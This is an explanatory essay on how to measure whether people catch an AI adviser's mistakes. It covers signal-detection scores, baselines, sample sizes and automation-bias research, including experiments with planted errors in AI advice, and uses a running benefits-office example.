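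The measure d′, from signal detection theory, shows the same thing in a single number. In a yes-or-no task, failing to switch to right advice is a false rejection, so d′ among these disagreements equals z(correct refusal rate) + z(correct switch rate). If the two rates add up to 100%, d′ is zero. The formula gives 0.04 without highlighting and 0.23 with it, though these values are approximate because they come from group averages. Highlighting may have helped a little, but both values are far below official A's 2.85.

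The same pattern appears in a larger analysis by Berger and colleagues, which covers more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI wrongly contradicted people, they kept their correct answer in 80% of cases, which matches official A's catch rate. But when the AI rightly contradicted them, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. These averages imply a d′ of roughly 0.4.

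Combining refusals and switches into one score can also make judgment seem to improve when it hasn't. If most advice is right, the score can go up simply because people follow more of it. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented its advice. Yet participants successfully overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

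Schemmer and colleagues leave out the cases in which the first answer matches the advice, because these don't show whether the person relied on it. If an official decides to refuse a claim, sees the system recommend refusal and then refuses it, the official may have relied on the system or on their own first judgment. This improves on the older method, still used in ten of the 22 studies, which counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even when the official would have made the same mistake alone.

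Leaving these cases out, though, makes the measure less useful as a test of judgment. Suppose an adviser makes ten mistakes, and an official's first answer is right on only four of those claims. If the official sticks to three of those four answers and catches none of the other mistakes, the correct refusal rate is 75%, but the catch rate is 30%. The correct refusal rate measures how well people defend a right answer once they have one. It excludes the mistakes that the official and the adviser share, which are the ones most likely to reach the claimant.

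Data from Berger and colleagues suggest that people and the AI often make the same mistake. The AI was wrong in 23% of cases on average. It wrongly contradicted the person in 13% of cases, and in the other 10% or so, the person had started out with the same wrong answer. If people kept their answer whenever the AI agreed with it, as Berger and colleagues assume in their model, they caught about 45% of the AI's mistakes overall, not 80%.

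Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that someone who has already worked through a case and given an answer is mentally prepared for the advice, and may react differently from someone who sees it immediately. The first answer could act as an anchor, which might partly explain why so few of their participants switched. Fogliato, Chappidi and Lungren (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two orders in radiology, showing the AI's findings either at the start or after the radiologist had made a provisional decision. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarizes research on the two orders and reports that answering first reduces over-reliance on wrong advice, but that experts who answer first are also less likely to use advice from an AI that is more accurate than they are.

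A benefits official who normally sees the recommendation at the top of the file will therefore probably catch more mistakes in a two-step test than at work. If the office wants to know how its officials perform now, it should test them in the usual order. It could also adopt the two-step procedure for real claims so that the test matches the work, but every claim would then take longer.

### What people would do without advice

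An 80% catch rate is hard to interpret without an *unaided baseline*, which is how well the same or comparable people do on the same cases without advice. Suppose officials working alone decide all ten of those claims correctly. Then Official A, who caught eight of the mistakes, did worse with the advice than without it. If officials working alone get only three of the ten right, A's result looks very good. The adviser's explanation may have pointed to a document that A would otherwise have skipped, or the tester may have made the planted mistakes too obvious.

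The baseline has to include claims on which the adviser is right, since good advice may make up for the harm from bad advice. In the hotel experiment, participants who saw only the verdict were right 55.5% of the time before the advice and 53.9% after it. But the researchers had selected the reviews so that the AI, normally 86% accurate, was right on only half of them. A test in which the adviser is wrong unusually often can measure how people respond to right and wrong advice, but not whether the adviser is useful in normal work.

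*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) recommends comparing the joint result with that of the human alone, that of the AI alone, and the best result anyone could achieve by combining the information in both. The averages from Berger and colleagues show why one comparison isn't enough. They imply that advice raised people's accuracy from about 69% to about 74%, which was still below the 77% that the AI achieved alone.

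The first answer in a two-step test is a convenient baseline, but advice on earlier cases can bias it. In their disease study, Von Felten and colleagues noticed that repeated use of the AI could influence the estimates participants gave *before* seeing its advice on a new patient. An official who has spent a morning using a system that flags fraud too readily may start to suspect fraud without being prompted.

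Collecting the baseline before people have used the system is safer. In one of the studies that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, 21 endoscopists diagnosed growths in 504 video clips without diagnostic advice, then diagnosed the same clips with advice at least two weeks later. If nobody can wait that long, or people would remember the cases, a separate group can work without advice. Suppose 80% of the unadvised officials would correctly pay a claim, but only 60% of the advised officials pay it after the adviser wrongly recommends refusing it. The advice has lowered the share by 20 percentage points, so about a quarter of the officials who would have been right followed the wrong advice. This estimate doesn't identify which officials followed it.

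### How many mistakes a test needs

Official A caught 8 out of 10 mistakes, but might have caught 6 or 10 in a different set of 10. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. For 8 out of 10, a standard method (Wilson's) gives a range of roughly 49% to 94%, so A might miss half of the adviser's mistakes or almost none.

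Ten mistakes are enough to tell A from B, who caught 1 out of 10 (an interval of about 2% to 40%). They are far too few to rank A above a colleague who caught 6 out of 10 (31% to 83%), so a manager who based bonuses on that ranking would largely be rewarding luck.

A's discrimination is also uncertain, with a d′ of 2.85 and an approximate 95% interval of 1.8 to 3.9. Most of that width comes from having only ten wrong recommendations, so adding more correct ones would help only slightly. With 80 catches out of 100, the interval for the catch rate would narrow to between 71% and 87%. But an adviser that is wrong on 10% of claims has to make about 1,000 claims to produce 100 mistakes, and one that is wrong on 1% has to make about 10,000. Planting errors is much quicker, although even airports, which test baggage screeners with planted images, have difficulty getting reliable scores for individuals.

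An office can get a more precise result by pooling its officials' responses. If 20 officials each review the same ten planted errors, their 200 responses show fairly well how staff handle those ten errors. They show much less about how staff would handle other errors, because all 20 officials may miss the same difficult one. Giving each official a different selection from a large set of errors makes the result depend less on any single error. The office would still know little about any one official, but it could find out whether its review process catches a useful share of mistakes.

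## Automation bias, and when not checking is reasonable

If a test contains enough mistakes, a supervisor can be fairly sure that officials are letting half of them through, but can't tell why. Researchers usually attribute such misses to *automation bias* (checking automated advice too little) or to *complacency* (monitoring an automated system too little because it seems to be working). People tend to use "automation bias" when a system recommends something and a person decides, and "complacency" when a person monitors a system that does the work itself, such as an autopilot.

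Both terms are critical, because "too little" implies that the person should have checked more. Whether they should have depends on how much time and effort a check would have taken and what it would have achieved.

### Acting on bad advice and missing what nobody flagged

Suppose the system recommends refusing a claim because the claimant has savings of £18,000. The bank statement in the file shows £1,800, but the official refuses the claim without opening the statement. This is an *error of commission*, which means acting on wrong advice.

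On another claim, the system raises no warning and the official approves it. The file contains payslips from two employers, although the claimant declared only one job. This is an *error of omission*, which means missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

A tester who plants only wrong recommendations will learn nothing about omissions, because an official can be very good at questioning the system's recommendations and still assume that an unflagged file is fine. To test for omissions, the tester has to put a problem in the file and make sure the system doesn't flag it.

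### The flight simulator experiment

In the 1990s, computers that monitored equipment and recommended actions were being installed in cockpits, power plants and intensive care units. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people who had such an aid with people who did the same job without one. They divided 80 student volunteers into two groups and tested them on a basic flight simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details.

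Each student flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They had to keep a moving circle centred with a joystick, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and other buttons when gauges went into the red. There were 100 of these events in all.

For half of the students, a computerised aid announced the events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid then failed to announce six events and gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted.

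| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | n/a |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six, and only one followed none.

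Still, the students did better overall with the aid. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly, and about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong. A supervisor who saw only the total scores would have been pleased with it.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. Adding a second crew member made no detectable difference, nor did displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction. Telling students that they *must* verify the instructions didn't reliably help either. Only teaching them about errors of commission and omission, and how to avoid them, helped. Students with this training followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for students with the normal training, but the training had no effect on how many unannounced events they missed.

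In Skitka's experiment, awareness of automation bias cut errors of commission by about a third but had no measurable effect on errors of omission. This is relevant to the AI Act's provision about such awareness.

### Attention, and evidence from medicine

In their research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argue that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention plays a central role in both. When someone has several things to do at once, the manual tasks tend to draw attention away from the automated one. In the simulator, the joystick needed constant attention while the aid monitored the gauges. In a benefits office, the phone and the next claimant in the queue compete for attention.

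Parasuraman and Manzey also found that experts are prone to both problems, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Skitka's results are consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since even students who had learned about the errors followed more than two of the six wrong instructions.

On this account, people can miss an error without deciding not to check, but some do decide not to. In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz studied employees who intentionally neglect to validate AI output, even when it contains systematic errors. Based on six experiments, they conclude that the underlying cause is a lack of accountability for monitoring. An official who means to check but gets distracted can catch the same share of errors as one who has decided not to check, though a quieter office would probably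 help only the distracted one.

Medicine has much the same problem. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed 74 studies, focusing on computer systems that advise clinicians. Most of the research showed that people did better overall with such systems. But in four pooled studies of clinical systems, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. For example, if 40% of clinicians would get a case wrong by themselves, about 50% would get it wrong after bad advice.

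Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found a stronger effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggested rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
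|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Every image came with a suggestion, so there was no unaided baseline, and the radiologists would have got some of these images wrong anyway. The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have encouraged them to trust the rest.

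### Where the evidence stands in 2026

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that automation bias persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that evidence of it in work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. How strong the bias is and how long it lasts seem to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. There is little long-term evidence, and researchers have limited access to data on how people use these systems in practice.

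In one of the larger experiments they cite, 2,784 participants worked on an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably.

The finding about effort makes it harder to call all of this a bias. People do less of most things when those things take more effort, and they are often right to. The same is true of the finding about attitudes if the people who liked AI did so because they had good experiences with it.

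### What a check is worth

Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected to the research on complacency, arguing that a missed error does not show complacency unless the person checked less than an optimal monitor would have. Someone with several instruments to watch cannot look at all of them at once, so even the best way of dividing their attention will miss something. To call such a person complacent, they wrote, is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the design of the system. *Complacency*, an article from the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes the passage and expresses some of the same doubts about the word.

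To apply the objection to AI advice, we need to know when a check is worth making. A check pays when

(chance that the advice is wrong) × (chance that a check finds the error) × (loss avoided) > cost of the check.

Suppose a wrong decision on a benefit claim does £1,000 of harm, and properly checking a recommendation costs £30 of an official's time. A check catches 80% of mistakes. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, a check prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × £1,000 = £40 of harm, which is more than it costs. If only 2% are wrong, it prevents an average of £16 of harm, which is less than it costs. Checking is worth the cost when more than 3.75% of recommendations are wrong.

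At an error rate of 2%, checking 1,000 recommendations would cost £30,000 and prevent about 16 wrong decisions, worth £16,000. An official who checks none of them is therefore acting as an optimal monitor would, despite having a catch rate of zero.

The calculation still overstates the benefit of checking because it leaves out the false rejection rate. Suppose officials who check also overturn 2% of the correct recommendations, and each such mistake does £1,000 of harm. At an error rate of 5%, these mistakes do 0.95 × 0.02 × £1,000 = £19 of harm per check. The net benefit falls from £40 to £21, so the check is no longer worth its cost.

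An official can check some claims and not others. Suppose the system is wrong on 2% of claims overall, but half of its mistakes are on the 10% of claims with badly scanned documents. Its error rate is then 10% on those claims and about 1% on the rest. Ignoring false rejections again, checking a badly scanned claim prevents £80 of harm on average, while checking any other claim prevents about £9. The best policy is to check only the badly scanned claims, which gives a catch rate of 40%.

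Now suppose a tester plants mistakes evenly across all the files. Only a tenth of these mistakes will be in badly scanned claims, so the same official will catch just 8% of the total. The official may score badly on the test because they decide what to check based on where the system usually goes wrong.

The optimal amount of checking is harder to work out for a real task. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) models how people should divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. Applying the model to existing data showed that participants with constantly and highly reliable automation had monitored it inefficiently by the model's standard. But they became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson considered inconsistent with complacency as the explanation for their poor monitoring.

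Their model also implied that the optimal way to divide attention was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas in the benefits example it depends heavily on reliability. So what counts as optimal depends on the task and on which costs the model includes, and anyone who accuses an official of complacency should be able to say which standard they are using.

The objection applies less well to the mammography experiment. The radiologists' job was to look at each image and rate it, so they could hardly have saved effort by not looking. But a radiologist who is torn between two neighbouring ratings, and who thinks the AI system is usually right, has some reason to choose the one it suggests. Missing an error this way is also reasonable, although it seems less so the further the suggestion is from what the image shows.

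### Misjudged odds and rare disasters

An official who decides not to check has to estimate the quantities in the calculation, and may get them badly wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues describe models in which people's reliance on a system depends on their own estimates of how likely it is to be right, how likely they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. Accepting a recommendation unchecked can therefore be reasonable given what the official believes, but still be a poor choice given the actual odds and stakes.

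The error rate is hard to learn from experience. Even if 5% of recommendations are wrong, an official who checks 20 has a 44% chance of finding no mistakes, because most recommendations are right and the checks miss some mistakes. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below the break-even point of 3.75%, the official would need about 100 checks in a row without finding a mistake. Few people are likely to wait that long before deciding a system is reliable.

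A case from the railways shows how little evidence can persuade people that something is safe. In May 2015, a team of British track workers had a near miss near Doncaster while walking back from a site with trains still running. Aerossurance recounts that they had made the same walk earlier without incident, so they assumed it would be fine after lunch. The whole team agreed afterwards that they had been complacent. Arguably, though, they had judged the risk of a rare event from a single walk.

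Some mistakes can also do far more harm than others. Suppose that 2% of recommendations are wrong, and that 19 out of 20 mistakes do £1,000 of harm, but the twentieth makes a family lose its home, a harm we might value at £30,000. The average mistake then does £2,450 of harm, and a check prevents £39 of harm on average, so it is worth its £30 cost after all. But a mistake that serious occurs only once in 1,000 recommendations. An official who has never seen one will estimate the harm of a mistake at £1,000 and stop checking.

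An official who stops checking also stops learning how reliable the system is. If an update raises the error rate from 2% to 6%, the official will not notice. A few random checks can therefore be worthwhile even when no single check would justify the effort on its own. The official's skill at finding mistakes may also fade. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. If something similar happens to officials, their later checks will find fewer mistakes and so be less useful.

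Skitka's study provides some evidence that people don't simply weigh the odds correctly. The aid was right 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in telling the students what to do. Afterwards, the students estimated both figures at about 81%. They underestimated the aid's reliability but still followed most of its wrong instructions. Overconfidence in the aid doesn't explain this, unless they were more confident during the flights than afterwards.

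The students with the aid also didn't clearly put the attention they saved to better use. If they had left the gauges to the aid so they could concentrate on the joystick, they should have kept the circle centred better than the students without an aid. They didn't, and they reported making just as much effort. But these were undergraduates meeting a course requirement, and no one would be hurt if they missed something. They had nothing to gain by checking, so we can't infer from the experiment how carefully they would watch the gauges with passengers on board.

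### Who bears the loss

The calculation so far puts the official's time and the claimant's loss on the same scale, but the official may weigh them differently. Suppose a wrong refusal does £1,000 of harm to the claimant, while the official expects at worst an uncomfortable conversation, which they would pay £100 to avoid. At an error rate of 5%, a check that takes £30 of the official's time saves them £4 on average. Not checking is then reasonable for the official but wrong for the office, which exists to pay people what they are entitled to.

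This may be part of why accountability matters in Le and Kunz's research. Making officials answer for mistakes brings their losses closer to the claimant's. But an official who suffers for every missed mistake and never for a needless rejection has a reason to reject too much.

The office also controls what a check costs. If the system's summary linked each savings figure to the right line of the bank statement, checking that figure might cost £5 instead of £30. Checking would then be worthwhile even at an error rate of 2%, where each check prevents £16 of harm on average. Moray and Inagaki's point about poor design applies here, because an office that makes checking slow has caused much of the problem when it complains about automation bias.

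### Why people say they check

The reasons people give for checking AI output are close to the terms of the calculation. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. They asked an open question about whether, why and how people check the results, and received 890 valid answers. Of those who gave valid answers, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do, and 24% said they rarely or never do.

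Many of those who check said that AI makes mistakes or that they don't trust it, which is a judgment about the chance of error. Others check when the topic is important, the answer is for work, or a mistake would embarrass them. Among those who don't check, some use AI only for entertainment or other things that don't matter much, and some trust it. Others object to the time it takes, like the respondent who wrote "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step". A few people checked at first and gradually stopped as their trust grew, which is reasonable if they checked enough to know the system was reliable and it hasn't changed since.

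The most common way to check, mentioned by a quarter of people, was to compare the answer with another source, such as a search engine or a website. That counts as independent judgment, at least if the other source doesn't draw on the same AI system.

A riskier habit is to check only when something looks wrong. About 11% said they check results that look suspicious or absurd, or that contradict what they already know. This saves a lot of effort and works well for obvious mistakes, but Kelley and colleagues point out that people may not check output whose only mistakes are hard to spot. For example, an official who checks only suspicious figures will approve savings of £18,000 as readily as savings of £1,800, because the larger figure looks no stranger.

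These results are self-reported, and people may well check less than they say. The survey was of the general public, who mostly decide for themselves how much a mistake matters, whereas an official whose decision affects a stranger's rent can't dismiss a mistake as unimportant.

### How to read a miss

When an official misses an AI system's mistake in ordinary work, the supervisor learns that the official did not protect the claimant in that case. To call the miss automation bias, the supervisor also needs to know whether checking would have been worthwhile, given the system's error rate, the possible harm and the time available. The miss is strong evidence of too little checking if the stakes were high and the official could have checked the claim in ten seconds, but weak evidence if the claim was routine and the system is nearly always right.

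The supervisor can find out more by looking at what the official did before accepting the advice. If the office's software records which documents people open, the supervisor can see whether the official opens them only for the badly scanned claims or for none, though not whether the official reads them. The supervisor can also ask how often the official thinks the system is wrong. An official who says 1% when the true figure is 5% needs better information. One who says 5% but has four minutes per file needs more time, and one who says 5%, has plenty of time and still doesn't check may need a reason to care. Aerossurance reports that Gemma Innes-Jones made a similar proposal in 2012, which was to drop the word "complacency" and ask whether the person failed to perceive a risk or perceived it and accepted it.

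An official with a good reason for not checking a claim may be free of blame, but no human has judged that claim. If an official sensibly leaves 90% of claims unchecked, the system is deciding those claims, and the ICO's objection to spot-checks applies here too. An office whose adviser is wrong 2% of the time can make checks quick enough to be worth doing on every claim. Otherwise, it should tell claimants that the system decides most claims and give them an easy way to contest the result.

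## Experiments that plant mistakes in AI advice

A supervisor who finds a missed mistake in real work rarely knows how many other mistakes there were, or what the official would have decided without the AI's advice. Researchers can find out both in an experiment, because they choose the cases and write the mistakes themselves. Several teams ran such experiments in 2025 and 2026, often with physicians, and some also tested ways to help people catch more mistakes.

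### What a wrong recommendation costs

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (the GPT-4o model) alongside their usual resources. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half received ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

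Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians who saw unchanged recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who saw errors planted in half of the recommendations averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). Physicians with unchanged recommendations also ranked the right diagnosis first more often, in 90.5% of cases compared with 76.1%.

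These averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians given planted errors put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases where the advice contained an error.

Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors. The 62% is therefore not a catch rate, because physicians who never opened a wrong recommendation may have reached the right diagnosis without catching a mistake.

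The trial also had no group without AI. Its registration, *Trust or Verify?*, describes two groups, both with access to ChatGPT. Some of the 14-point difference may therefore come from help that one group didn't get. If physicians without AI would also have scored 73%, the mixture of right and wrong recommendations didn't lower the score of the group that received it.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did include people who worked alone. Their three experiments, with 1,372 people, used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

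Participants with access to AI could consult a chatbot inside the survey as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the obvious but wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory.

| Condition | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, with the right answer | 71.0% |
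| Chatbot available, with the wrong answer | 31.5% |

Access to a chatbot lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points when the chatbot was wrong and raised it by 25 when the chatbot was right. Participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 80% of the time. Accuracy fell by much less than that because many of those who followed it would have made the same mistake anyway. The planted answer was the one that many people come up with by themselves, and more than half of the answers from people without a chatbot were wrong.

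Participants opened the chatbot on only about half of the questions, and the 14-point figure includes the questions where they didn't. If those who opened it were as good at the puzzles as everyone else, its wrong answers misled roughly 60% of the ones who would have been right on their own. The true share may be lower, because people who opened the chatbot more often tended to enjoy effortful thinking less and may have been worse at the puzzles anyway.

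Participants who had access to the chatbot were more confident on average than those who worked alone (77% versus 65%), even though about half of its answers were wrong. Confidence was not significantly lower among participants who happened to get more wrong answers from it. A supervisor would probably not find the missed mistakes by asking officials how sure they were.

Some people don't know the answer and would say so if nobody advised them. In a July 2026 preprint, Marcoccia and colleagues tested 3,132 people with advice engineered to be wrong, and "I don't know" answers nearly vanished. An accuracy score can hide this harm, because "I don't know" and a wrong answer both count as zero.

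### Suspicion of the right things

Shaw and Nave recorded how often participants followed the chatbot's right and wrong answers, so we can calculate catch rates and false rejection rates. The table gives these rates for the questions on which participants consulted the chatbot. The values of d′, the measure of discrimination, are approximate because they come from group averages.

| Experiment and condition | Catch rate | False rejection rate | d′ |
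|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.62 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 0.19 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per question | 27.7% | 32.6% | −0.14 |
| Experiment 3, no payment or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.31 |
| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.22 |

With 30 seconds per question, participants rejected right answers slightly more often than wrong ones, so they showed no sign of telling them apart. Someone who looked only at the catch rate would have thought that the time limit had made people a little more careful. (Shaw and Nave counted a question as wrong if time ran out, so some of these rejections may be people who didn't finish typing.)

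Payment and feedback worked much better. Participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and after every question they learned whether they had been right. They caught twice as many of the chatbot's wrong answers as participants without payment or feedback, and they rejected fewer of its right ones. If feedback had only taught them that the chatbot was unreliable, they would probably have rejected more of its right answers too.

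Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, so we can't tell which of them helped. An office could copy the payment fairly easily, but it couldn't tell officials after each claim whether they had decided correctly, because it relies on them to work out the right answer. It could give such feedback in training, using old claims with known answers, though the benefit might fade once the feedback stopped. Even with payment and feedback, participants followed 58% of the wrong answers.

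Participants who rejected a wrong answer did not always find the right one. Across all the experiments, when participants consulted the chatbot and its answer was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but gave another wrong answer 7.1% of the time. Under the time limit, more than two-thirds of the rejections led to another wrong answer.

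Shaw and Nave call the 73.2% "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopted an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. But they inferred the lack of scrutiny from people's answers. Someone who thought about the bat-and-ball problem for two minutes and still decided on 10 cents would count as surrendering if the chatbot had given the same answer. Some people probably couldn't catch the mistakes, since participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed wrong answers less often in the first experiment. The improvement with payment and feedback suggests that others could have caught them but hadn't tried hard enough.

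### An adviser that gets worse

An AI adviser may work well for months and then start making mistakes, perhaps after an update. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, simulated this with heart sounds. Their 48 participants, whom they describe as physicians although 18 were final-year medical students, listened to 40 recordings and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI system had been 96% accurate in earlier testing, but had edited its recommendations so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last ten.

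Participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. Every recommendation in the last ten was wrong, so 58% is also the catch rate, and there is no false rejection rate to compare it with. The catch rate is higher than in the puzzle experiments, but there were only two possible answers, so someone who ignored the system and tossed a coin would have caught half of its mistakes.

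The first ten recordings give a rough idea of that rate. The system was right on nine of them and participants were right on 8.1 on average, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it. They must have rejected between 10% and 21% of the correct recommendations, depending on how many participants caught the system's one mistake. Many were therefore willing to overrule the system from the start, but they were not very good at choosing when to do it.

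Half of the participants classified each sound before they saw the recommendation, and could then change their answer. Researchers call this *cognitive forcing* because it makes people think about the case first. The first answers also provided a baseline for unaided accuracy, which stayed about the same throughout, so the recordings had not become harder. From the eleventh recording onwards, participants were less accurate with the system than without it.

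On the last ten recordings, participants who answered before seeing the recommendation caught 52% of the mistakes, while those who saw it first caught 65%. Schlicker and colleagues had expected the opposite, because earlier research had found that answering first reduces over-reliance. The statistical evidence for this reversal is fairly weak (p = 0.037 for the interaction between group and block), and the two groups did about equally well overall, so it is safer to conclude that answering first did not help than that it does harm.

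Even participants who first judged every recording themselves gave up right answers. Their confidence in their first answers fell over the experiment, although those answers stayed as accurate as before, and it fell sooner than their trust in the system did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure may have led people to doubt themselves instead of the system.

Self-doubt can be reasonable in this situation. Suppose a physician judges 75% of heart sounds correctly and believes that the system judges 96% correctly and that the two make mistakes independently. When they disagree, either the system is right and the physician wrong (0.96 × 0.25 = 0.24) or the reverse (0.04 × 0.75 = 0.03). The system is therefore eight times as likely to be right, so the physician should usually defer to it.

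But this physician should also notice how often they and the system disagree. If the system were 96% accurate, as advertised, the two would disagree on about 27% of recordings, and seven or more disagreements in ten recordings would happen less than 1% of the time. When the system is always wrong, they disagree whenever the physician is right, which is seven or eight times in ten. So a participant who answered first had good evidence that something was wrong, even without being sure about any single heart sound.

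Few of them seem to have used it. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned a decline in reliability without prompting, and only 18 did when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed. For the last ten recordings, the picture of the sound on the screen came from a different recording. This gave participants an extra clue, but it also means we can't separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the wrong advice.

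### Learning from what happens next

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments with 105 and 118 people who said they worked as doctors. The participants imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. They saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time, and an AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. After deciding whether to treat each patient, they learned whether the patient had recovered, whereas participants in the heart-sound experiment were not told whether they were right.

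The classification was meaningless because a patient's label had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug did nothing. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues treat the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating.

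| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Useful drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians treated patients according to the label, and after 60 patients they still believed the label meant something. With the useful drug, following the label would have deprived many patients of an effective treatment.

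However, their evidence against the label was weaker than it looks. With the useful drug, the average participant treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. In groups that small, luck alone can easily make the recovery rates differ by 20 percentage points in either direction. A physician who first believed in a modest difference had little reason to change their mind.

The ratings of the useless drug are harder to defend. The average participant saw about 34 treated and 26 untreated patients, and both groups recovered equally often. These results are very hard to reconcile with a rating of 68, though they don't rule out a small benefit. The participants may have based this rating on the 70% of treated patients who recovered and forgotten to compare them with the untreated ones.

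Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the system may have been appropriate, because nobody can have prior knowledge about an invented disease. The experiment also repeated one labeling mistake 60 times, so each physician had only one error to catch or miss.

In the puzzle experiments, feedback told people whether their answer was right. In the drug experiments, it told them whether a patient recovered, which can happen despite bad advice. Most jobs provide the second kind of feedback, if any. A benefits official may learn that a claimant has appealed, but many people with a good case never appeal. Such feedback would probably help officials less than feedback helped Shaw and Nave's participants.

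### Warnings and warning signals

The simplest remedy is to tell people that the system can be wrong. In the 1990s flight simulator, the word "Verify" next to each instruction had no detectable effect, and warnings about chatbots seem to do little better. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research on whether people notice plausible but false information from a chatbot. They found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies they examined. In one experiment, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

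A general warning can make an official more willing to reject advice, but it has no obvious way of improving their ability to tell good advice from bad, because it doesn't help them choose between two recommendations. More specific information seems to work better. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which people detected more errors after reading descriptions of where the system tended to fail. People also relied less on wrong answers when sources were cited, presumably because the answers were easier to check. Explanations without sources, however, could make people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

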